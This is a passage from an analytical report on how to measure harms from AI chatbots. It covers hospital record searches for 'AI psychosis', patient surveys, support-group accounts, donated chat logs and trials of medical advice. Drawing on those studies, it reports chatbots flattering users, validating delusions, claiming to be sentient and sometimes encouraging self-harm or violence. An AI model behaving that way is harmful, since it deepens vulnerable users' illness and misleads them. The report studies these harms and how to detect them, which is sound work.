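That left 73 patients, whom two raters divided into three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, which is the study's definition of AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI neutrally, for instance to search for recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher decided the rest. Reclassifying a few borderline patients would change the number with AI psychosis from 28 to perhaps 25 or 31.

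| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients searched | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Patients with possible harm of any kind | 38 (0.07%) | Not counted |
| Patients with delusions or other psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The two studies' findings are closer than their headline figures, because most of the Danish cases did not involve delusions. The Vanderbilt percentage is also low partly because its denominator includes everyone in mental health care, although only people with a psychotic disorder could be counted as cases. If one in ten of those 215,712 people had such a disorder, the percentage among people with the disorder would be 0.13%.

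Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (17.6%) and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. The researchers suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors may also ask more about recent habits during a first episode than when a long-standing patient relapses. The comparison groups also contain only patients whose notes mentioned AI, so a comparison with all Vanderbilt patients with psychosis would be more informative.

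Patients with a first episode of psychosis may have had other psychiatric problems before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients must have been admitted earlier for something else.

The raters also assigned each of the 28 patients to one of four roles that a chatbot might play in psychosis.

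| Role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many messages | 0 |

One patient fitted none of the roles. Only the three "catalyst" cases match the popular idea of a chatbot that drives a healthy person mad, and even those ratings are based on clinicians' notes rather than a test of cause and effect. The zero for "coauthor" is weak evidence, because the raters had no chat logs and could hardly recognise a story that developed over hundreds of messages from a sentence or two in the notes. The UCSF patient's chat with ChatGPT about her dead brother might have fitted this role, but her doctors knew that because they had read the chat itself.

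### Patients who don't tell and staff who don't ask

Neither study measures incidence, the number of new cases in a defined population over a defined time. The patients were in care for different lengths of time, and staff did not reliably record when the chatbot use or the symptoms began. More importantly, staff at neither hospital system routinely asked about chatbots. If a patient's notes contain no reference to a chatbot, the patient may not have used one, may not have mentioned it, or may have told a nurse who did not think it worth writing down.

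Asking patients about chatbot use turns up far more of it than searching their records. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked adults on their first visit to a psychotherapy outpatient unit in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026, "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?" Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) said yes. In the Danish records, 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%) had any mention of a chatbot, even for writing a letter.

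Differences in timing and patients could explain part of the gap. The Danish search ended before the German survey began, and chatbots became more popular in the meantime. The German clinic mostly treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders and similar conditions, and very few of its patients had a psychotic disorder. But 30% is not an outlier, since *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a Dutch study in which 38% of 771 adults with a current or past mental health condition had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints.

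Asking patients also revealed some of the uses that the Danish researchers had classed as potentially harmful. In answers to an open question, four patients in Essen mentioned calorie tracking or weight loss, one of whom had bulimia at the time. Another patient had chatted with a bot while planning a suicide attempt, to have someone to talk to. Of 121 patients who had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful. A doctor would want to know about an unhelpful answer, even if it was not necessarily harmful.

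Many people who ask chatbots for mental health advice do not tell anyone. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About a fifth had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63.3% had told no one, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Those who had asked for advice were more likely than other respondents to have spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, so lack of access to doctors does not by itself explain why so few told an adult.

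*Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, found a similar pattern in medical care generally. Of 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, 428 (82.5%) answered "No" when asked whether they had told a physician. The survey did not confirm that they attended the visit, so some may have had no opportunity to tell anyone. Reluctance is probably not the only reason people didn't tell a physician, since 71.8% of all respondents thought physicians should ask about AI use.

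Clinicians may also know about chatbot use without recording it. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 American Psychological Association survey in which 77% of 1,200 psychologists had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. If that many clinicians encounter chatbot use, one reason so few notes mention it may be that staff consider it unimportant.

Searches also miss cases described in words that aren't on the list of search terms. ChatGPT was the only product name on the Danish list, so a search would have missed a note about a patient who talked all night to Replika or "his AI". Vanderbilt's wider list reduced this problem, but no keyword search can identify the case of the 13-year-old girl in London if her parents never mention what they saw on her phone.

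### More notes without more patients

In both places, staff became more aware of chatbots during the period. The number of Danish notes that mentioned them rose over time, and Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff learning to recognise the technology. Suppose chatbots worsen the illness of 20 patients every year, and staff record 5% of these cases in the first year, 20% in the second and 50% in the third. The notes would then show 1, 4 and 10 cases, a tenfold increase even though the number of patients harmed each year stayed the same.

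Hospitals are also more likely to search their records when their staff have already noticed cases. Vanderbilt clinicians, for example, began their study after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The first hospitals to publish may therefore have more cases, or more attentive staff, than the average hospital.

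Individual clinicians' impressions vary widely. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, a quarter of the number found in the whole centre's records over more than three years. This psychologist may see unusually many such patients, or similar patients of other clinicians may be missing from the records. The same report mentions a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year and found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two. Chatbots may have come up because forensic evaluations cover a person's history in detail, but people facing such charges are not typical patients.

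John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who helped devise the four roles used at Vanderbilt, had the opposite experience. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he recalls reading the news and expecting a wave of patients in his clinic that never came. The records are compatible with both experiences, because Vanderbilt's 28 patients amount to about one every six weeks across a large medical centre. At that rate, many specialists would see none in a year, while one with an interest in the subject might see several.

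### How far the true number could be from the count

The next table shows how many patients there would be if the studies had classified every case correctly but staff had recorded only some of them.

| | Found in the notes | If staff recorded one in two | If staff recorded one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, any possible harm | 38 (0.07%) | 76 (0.14%) | 760 (1.4%) |
| Denmark, delusions | 11 (0.02%) | 22 (0.04%) | 220 (0.4%) |
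| Vanderbilt, AI psychosis | 28 (0.013%) | 56 (0.026%) | 560 (0.26%) |

Nobody knows which column is closest to the true figure. If Danish patients had used chatbots as often as those in Essen, there would have been about 16,000 users, and the notes would have mentioned only one in 130 of them. Multiplying the 38 harmed patients by 130 would give about 4,900, or 9% of everyone in care. This is almost certainly too high, because a doctor is much more likely to write down that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it explained a diagnosis. Chatbots were also less widely used for most of the Danish period.

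The count could also be too high. Some of the 38 patients may have been getting worse anyway and just happened to talk to a chatbot, or about one, at the time. If that was true of half of them, and staff recorded only half of the real cases, the two errors would cancel out and the true number would still be 38. The studies therefore show that clinicians in two large systems have seen patients whose chatbot use appeared to make them worse, but not whether such patients make up one in ten thousand or one in a hundred.

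### The same percentage by accident

The Danish 0.07% equals OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted users in a given week, whatever the cause of their symptoms. The Danish researchers counted psychiatric patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, in almost three years of records, and most of those 38 had neither delusions nor mania. Counting only the patients with delusions would have lowered the Danish figure to 0.02%, and a longer list of search terms might have raised it.

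The Vanderbilt researchers make a similar comparison, writing that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates. But it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's estimate for weekly users. It is closer to OpenAI's 0.01% figure, which is a share of messages, not people. Even an exact match would mean little, because the Vanderbilt figure depends heavily on what staff chose to write down.

### Asking every patient

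Researchers led by Hamilton Morrin at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust are planning a similar search. In their project, *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, they plan to count mentions of chatbots in anonymised records and find out which groups of patients use them and how. They will also review a set of records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use was linked to their symptoms. Reading these records could reveal descriptions of chatbot use that a keyword search would miss, but it cannot identify use that nobody recorded.

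To measure frequency, staff have to ask every patient about chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues recommend first saying that many people use tools like ChatGPT, including for mental health, so that the patient does not feel judged, and raising the subject again at later visits. They found no validated screening question and no standard way to document the answer. The question used in Essen is a possible starting point. Patients seem to have understood it, since every system they named was a chatbot of the intended kind, but 236 of the 1,048 did not answer.

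The answer should go into a fixed field or code in the record, not only into free-text notes, where someone has to find it later. The field needs at least three options: yes, no and not asked. Notes rarely distinguish the last two, so the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers could not tell how many of their patients were non-users.

A patient's record would need to show how much they use a chatbot, as well as whether they use one, so that researchers can separate daily users from people who tried it once. Having used one would not be a warning sign on its own. In a survey reported by PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026), 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for their mental health at least once, but only 3.6% did so daily. Repeating the question at each visit would help to date any increase.

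When hospitals routinely record an exposure, researchers can check whether it tends to precede illness, as they have with cannabis. SciTechDaily's *Massive Study Warns Marijuana Use in Teens* (2026) describes a study of 463,396 American adolescents who were all asked about cannabis during ordinary check-ups. This let researchers follow both users and non-users to the age of 26. Those who reported using cannabis in the past year were twice as likely to be diagnosed later with a psychotic disorder, and their use was recorded on average about two years before the psychiatric diagnosis. This order makes it less likely that the illness led to the drug use, although other differences between the two groups could still explain some of the link.

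Researchers studying chatbot users also need comparison patients, and patients from before ChatGPT's launch are a poor choice. *Millennials, Gen Z Suffering Increased Rates Of Psychosis, Schizophrenia* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that new cases of psychosis among people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. A hospital that compared its young patients in 2026 with those in 2016 might therefore find more psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Comparing users with non-users in the same year avoids this problem, provided researchers also account for how ill the patients were to begin with.

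One hospital would probably have too few patients to show whether heavy chatbot use is linked to relapse. Suppose 1,000 people with psychosis answer the question, and 300 of them use chatbots heavily. Within a year, 90 of the heavy users (30%) and 175 of the others (25%) relapse. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if chatbots had no effect. With 10,000 patients and the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. To reach that number, several hospitals would have to ask the same question in the same words and record the answers the same way.

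## What can affected people and their families report?

Many people who are harmed never see a doctor, but they or their relatives may be willing to describe what happened. Researchers have gathered such accounts through open calls for reports, and have collected chat logs donated by people who say a chatbot harmed them. Surveys of representative samples also include people who were not harmed, so they are the only one of these sources that can be used to estimate the share of people harmed.

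### 185 accounts from a support group

The Human Line Project is a Montreal support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. From August 2025 to early February 2026, it gathered accounts through a form on its website, removed identifying details, and passed them to researchers at King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports their analysis. The researchers discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts from users and 90 second-hand accounts, most of them from close relatives and partners.

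Pairs of raters with clinical experience read the accounts and found delusions in 102 of them. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 accounts, 39 mentioned a hospital admission and 31 a lost job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

The figure of 102 is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Before a third rater settled the disagreements, the pairs gave the same rating for delusions 70.8% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A short account written months later may not show how firmly someone held a belief, or whether they ever doubted it. Nobody verified the diagnoses or the events.

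### What relatives notice

The users and the people close to them described different things.

| Mentioned in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

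The gap is 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight. People who have lost insight no longer recognise that something is wrong with their thinking, so they are unlikely to fill in a form about being harmed by a chatbot. Most people who do report have probably recovered at least some insight, and those who have died cannot report. A system that collects reports only from users can therefore miss the worst cases. But relatives seldom mentioned that the chatbot had encouraged harm, probably because few of them had read the conversations.

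Morrin and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, that relatives may report more severe or more conspicuous cases. A woman whose marriage has collapsed has more reason to write to a support group than one whose husband stays up late with ChatGPT. Second-hand accounts did mention continuing symptoms more often than first-hand ones (26.7% against 6.3%). But hospital admissions were almost equally common in both groups, which is surprising if the relatives' cases were much more severe.

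Part of the isolation gap may come from the form, which included a question for relatives about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and listed isolation among the harms they could tick. It had no such question about insight, so that gap is harder to explain this way. Relatives were also more likely than users to describe a first mental illness (58.9% against 31.6%), but the form had no question for them about earlier diagnoses, so some may not have mentioned one.

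People also tend to think that AI affects others more than themselves. In a survey reported in King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. A relative may similarly blame a chatbot when someone becomes withdrawn, even if the withdrawal began before the person used it. Researchers would need to ask a user and a relative the same questions about the same episode to find out how much of the gap between self-reports and reports about others is real.

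Relatives can report only what they notice. A psychiatrist quoted in Gavin's *AI and psychosis* advises families to watch for people who pull away from others or fall behind with work, school or chores. Neither sign is specific to chatbot use, and the people most at risk may conceal their use. *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of users in many countries, found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional thinking were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI.

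The dates in the accounts do not settle whether the GPT-4o update of April 2025 caused a wave of cases. In most of the 86 accounts that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. But the form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent events than old ones. This tendency alone could produce a peak in mid-2025, even if chatbots had been harming people at a steady rate for years.

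### Nineteen donated chat logs

Donated chat logs can show conversations that relatives rarely see. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, some in response to a public call from the researchers and others through the Human Line Project, so the same person could appear in both this study and the one of 185 accounts.

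The researchers wrote definitions for 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model label every message. On a sample of 560, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, because those labels were the most sensitive. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal, but for only 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

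More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may both write them and stay longer.

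Providers already had these messages but could not have known from the text alone which users had been harmed. Talk of awakening machines, romance and secret discoveries also appears in fiction and role-play, and Moore and colleagues warn that their labels cannot be used to tell delusional conversations from others. The researchers knew which conversations to read because the users or their families had come forward. For some of the 19, journalists had also corroborated the events described in the logs.

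The donors' logs also kept each person's conversations together, about 250 on average, while a provider's analysts might see them only separately. Sharma and colleagues could not link one person's conversations, so they would have seen only fragments of a belief that grew over dozens of chats.

However, the study has no comparison group. Heavy users who came to no harm might have received just as much flattery, in which case flattery alone would not explain why these 19 became deluded. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusions, so the study cannot show how often people who feel harmed by a chatbot are delusional. The researchers had no medical records, and some logs did not cover the person's whole history with chatbots. Asking unharmed heavy users to donate their logs would make the results much easier to interpret.

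### Surveys that ask about harm

Most representative surveys ask whether people use chatbots or find them helpful. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, for example, 91.7% of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice at least somewhat helpful. That figure doesn't show how many were harmed, since people can be pleased with bad advice.

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 come closer. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports Gallup's findings on health advice. The Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues included questions about happiness and relationships. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) covers a British survey that asked about experiences of harm from AI in general. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*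 covers a poll commissioned by the charity. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Source | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 US adults, October to December 2025 | Skipping a visit to a health professional in the past 30 days because of AI advice | 14% of recent users of AI health advice |
| Raynes and Maese | Same survey | Receiving AI health advice they believed was unsafe | 11% of recent users |
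| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Whether chatbots help or hurt their happiness and relationships | 5% say hurt happiness, 7% relationships |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, November 2024 | Encountering harms from AI | 67% at least a few times |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, October to November 2025 | Effects of using a chatbot for mental health | 11% of such users say it triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis |

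The British survey has a strong sample. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes it as coming from a probability-based panel, meaning one recruited by random selection. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that the harms people most commonly encountered were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). But "encountered" is a broad word, and someone who recognised a fake video and scrolled past it has encountered a deepfake without necessarily being hurt by it.

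The Pew percentages include the half of adults who don't use chatbots. Among users alone, about 10% say chatbots hurt their happiness and 14% say chatbots hurt their relationships. These are people's own judgments of what their lives would have been like without chatbots, and a gradual change is easy to miss. Repeated surveys of the same people can detect gradual changes better.

Gallup's question about skipped visits is more concrete. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the wording and a sample size of 2,407. People had to say whether they had skipped a visit they "otherwise would have" made, so they again had to guess what they would have done without the AI's information. Skipping a visit is also not necessarily harmful, because the chatbot may have been right that a cold would clear up.

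Gallup's projection that 14 million Americans skipped a visit looks too high. If 14% of recent users of AI health advice skipped one, the projection implies 100 million recent users, but only 25% of adults, or roughly 66 million people, said they had used AI for health information at all. Even if all 66 million were recent users, 14% of them would be about 9 million.

The question about unsafe advice has a different weakness. Like thumbs-down ratings, it misses bad advice that people did not recognise as bad.

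### Memory, wording and an implausible result

Asking only about the past 30 days reduces forgetting, but people often remember events as more recent than they were. Someone who skipped an appointment in September may report it in November as if it happened in the past month. News stories can also change how people explain the past. After reading about AI-associated psychosis, a mother may remember her son's illness as starting with his chatbot use, although he had stopped sleeping weeks before that. Dated messages in a donated log can correct such mistakes.

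The wording of a question can suggest an answer. Asking people whether AI made them skip a visit will probably produce more positive answers than asking whether they skipped one and then why. Pew's question was more balanced because it let people say that chatbots helped, hurt or did neither. Moore and colleagues invited volunteers to a study of whether chatbots might "unintentionally cause harm". This wording is good for finding cases but would be bad for measuring how common harm is, because people with nothing to complain about have little reason to respond.

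Mental Health UK's result shows that survey answers can be hard to interpret. About 740 of the 2,000 people had used a chatbot for their mental health, and the 11% of them who reported psychotic symptoms amount to about 81 people, or 4% of the whole sample. That is about 150 times the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders that Jongsma and colleagues estimated. The figures are not directly comparable, since the poll also covers mild symptoms and people who were already ill. But just as many users (11%) said that chatbots had made them more anxious or depressed, even though these complaints are far more common than psychosis.

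Some people may have misunderstood the question. The charity's summary gives "hallucinations or delusions" as examples of symptoms. "Hallucination" is also the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, so a respondent whose chatbot had invented a fact might have ticked the box. Follow-up interviews with the 81 people could show how many had experienced symptoms of psychosis.

### How careless answers can swamp a rare harm

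Some survey respondents tick boxes without reading them. In a large sample, this hardly affects the estimate of a common experience, but it can badly distort the estimate of a rare one. Suppose 5,000 people answer a survey question about whether a chatbot has caused them a particular harm. Everyone who was harmed says yes, and 1% of the others say yes by mistake.

| True rate of the harm | True "yes" answers | False "yes" answers | Rate the survey reports | Share of "yes" answers that are true |
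|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 45 | 10.9% | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | about 50 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5 | about 50 | 1.1% | 9% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the survey's estimate of harm would be eleven times too high. Among 50,000 people, there would be 50 true reports of harm and 500 false ones. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate. A classifier's false alarms cause the same problem, but here the errors come from the respondents.

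An error rate of 1% is plausible. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website that pays research participants. They removed 44 (4.4%) for failing at least one of two attention checks. Not all 44 would have wrongly reported a rare harm, but some careless people may also have passed both checks.

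Careless answers can also create a false link between two questions. Among AI users with a raised score for psychosis risk, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI. Someone who agrees with everything scores high on both questionnaires, so a few such people would strengthen the apparent link between the two. The sample was also not representative, so the percentages cannot be applied to young Americans in general.

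Researchers can reduce the problem by contacting everyone who says yes and asking what happened, when, and with which chatbot. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, they would have to interview only 55 people to find the five real cases.

Small surveys include too few cases to measure rare harms precisely, even if everyone answers carefully. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 1% of 496 Americans said chatbots had made their loneliness much worse. That is about five people, so with sampling error alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%.

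### Asking people about their friends

Surveys can find more cases by asking people about their friends and relatives, but the answers can make a harm seem much more common than it is. In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, nearly 60% of respondents knew someone who had described or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot. If each respondent knows 100 people and the cases are spread evenly, only 0.9% of people would need to be affected to produce that result. Several respondents may also be describing the same person.

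In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of Astral Codex Ten about their friends and family to estimate how often AI-associated psychosis occurs. His post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* puts the yearly rate at about 1 in 10,000 people under a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 under a strict one.

If each of those readers could answer for 100 people, together they would cover about 416,000, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 42 cases. But if 1% of the readers reported a case by mistake, that would also produce 42, so the method depends on careful answers. The blog's readers and their friends are also not a representative sample.

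Opinion polls about harm to other people are weaker evidence still. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans thought chatbots hurt lonely, depressed or stressed users than thought they helped them. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots did more to hurt and 19% said they did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Many respondents may never have met anyone who uses a chatbot for loneliness.

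### Pooling individual reports

Open calls produce detailed accounts, but someone has to combine them before a pattern becomes visible. In June 2025 Jessica Dai and three colleagues proposed a system for this in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People would report their experiences with a particular AI system, and an administrator would analyse the reports as they accumulated. Certain results would lead to action, such as a company withdrawing a model or a hospital changing its rules for using a product.

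Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of reports pooled in the US system for reporting suspected vaccine injuries helped to show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Analysts needed many cases, with each patient's age and sex, to see this pattern.

By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from such patterns.

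An administrator also has to account for some groups being more willing to report than others. Suppose men under 25 make up 15% of a chatbot's users and 40% of its reports of delusions. If they are at most twice as likely as other users to report the same harm, they could account for up to 26% of reports without being harmed more often. A 40% share would then suggest that they are at greater risk, but only if the assumption about their willingness to report is correct.

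Checking the reports every week raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance to mistake coincidence for a pattern. One method uses a sequential test, which keeps the overall risk below a chosen limit however often the analyst checks.

It also matters who runs the reporting system. An AI company knows when it changed a model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside organisation can pressure the company through the press or the courts, but it has less information and often depends on temporary funding. Either could receive too few reports, or many false ones from people with a grievance.

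Social media has sometimes served as a makeshift reporting system. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread widely on Twitter before OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with "spiritual delusions" linked to ChatGPT, some of which had been going on for weeks. These stories reached national magazines but prompted no comparable response. Dai and colleagues think the delusions were probably harder to fix, but suggest that individual stories on Reddit were also less persuasive than thousands of similar complaints on Twitter. Reports of a harm may never spread on social media if it affects few people or the examples aren't funny.

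As of the June 2026 version of their paper, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their closest working example covers only one hospital system, where staff send in comments on errors made by an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. Researchers grouped the comments and found recurring types of error that could affect patients' safety.

The Human Line Project has the beginnings of such a system for chatbots. It has collected individual reports, which Morrin and colleagues have analysed together once. A full system would also need continuous analysis, separate counts for each model, and an agreement on how many reports, and of what kind, would oblige someone to act.

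## What happens after users act on AI advice?

Researchers can follow up with everyone who received advice, including people who ignored it, people who benefited and people who were harmed without noticing. An open call for reports attracts mainly people who believe a chatbot has hurt them.

Before an answer can affect someone's life, the person has to understand it, believe it and act on it. The result may then follow minutes or years later. In the invented stroke case, the log could contain better evidence of whether the person understood and believed the answer than of whether they acted on it and what happened as a result.

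| Step | What the man did | What the log could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Took the second answer to mean that a short break was acceptable | A follow-up question that reveals a misreading |
| Belief | Apparently trusted the answer | His thumbs-up |
| Action | Stopped the tablets two days later | A plan, if he typed one |
| Result | Had a stroke five weeks later | Nothing, unless he came back, as some users do to express regret |

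A longer delay, such as the three months in the bromide case, gives users more time to get other advice. Even in five weeks, the man with the bruises could have read the leaflet in the packet, talked to his sister and asked a second chatbot. He might remember all three and still not know which had persuaded him.

Patients can record what influences their health decisions as it happens. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of people seeking health care, participants filled in diary questionnaires and supplied transcripts of their AI chats. The questions covered whether they had consulted more than one AI tool that day, what they had discussed with a doctor, and how the doctor's advice differed from the AI's. Dated entries can show which advice came first, although keeping a diary may make people think harder about the advice than they otherwise would.

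### Correct answers that did not help

In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues tested how well people can use a chatbot's medical knowledge. Working with doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain, and asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do next. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R), and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The results below come from a Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

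| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or choosing a course of action. The models alone outscored the people using them by about 60 percentage points on the condition but only 12 on the course of action, partly because the models chose the right action little more than half the time.

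According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people tended to give information bit by bit, and incomplete or irrelevant details easily distracted the chatbots. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Two people described symptoms of the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of suddenly having the "worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised immediate medical care. The other called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested lying down in a dark room.

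Tests of answers miss this problem because they usually start with a complete description of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the stage these tests skip the "preformulation gap". In a consultation, the doctor finds out what worries the patient, questions the patient's explanation, and turns the story into a medical problem. A test that supplies the finished problem cannot show whether a chatbot would do this. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) blames training, which teaches models to continue text and please the user, but not to notice what the user has left out.

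A log would not show the mistake either, because it would contain a user's description of a "terrible" headache and advice that suits many such headaches. Bean and colleagues knew the advice was wrong because they had written the scenario. In real life, a doctor might find out only from a brain scan.

The trial has limits. The participants were acting out a script, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms better or press harder for an answer. They also chose a course of action but did not have to carry it out. The models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones, though the team plans a similar study in other countries and languages.

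Newer work mostly tests models without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests affects how many failures they find. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses a test closer to a consultation, checking whether newer models ask key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans.

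TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of 98 real patients who talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before an urgent appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in 2025. Clinicians watched the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, since all the patients used AMIE. They also had a doctor's appointment ahead of them, which someone asking a chatbot at home may not have.

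### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Even users who understand an answer may believe it because it is what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In three further experiments on personal conflicts, 2,405 people in the United States received either sycophantic replies, which endorsed what they had done, or replies that disapproved of it. The experiments compared the two groups' average ratings.

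| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real past conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about half a point on a seven-point scale of willingness to repair. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers chose situations in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so less willingness to apologise was not necessarily a bad outcome.

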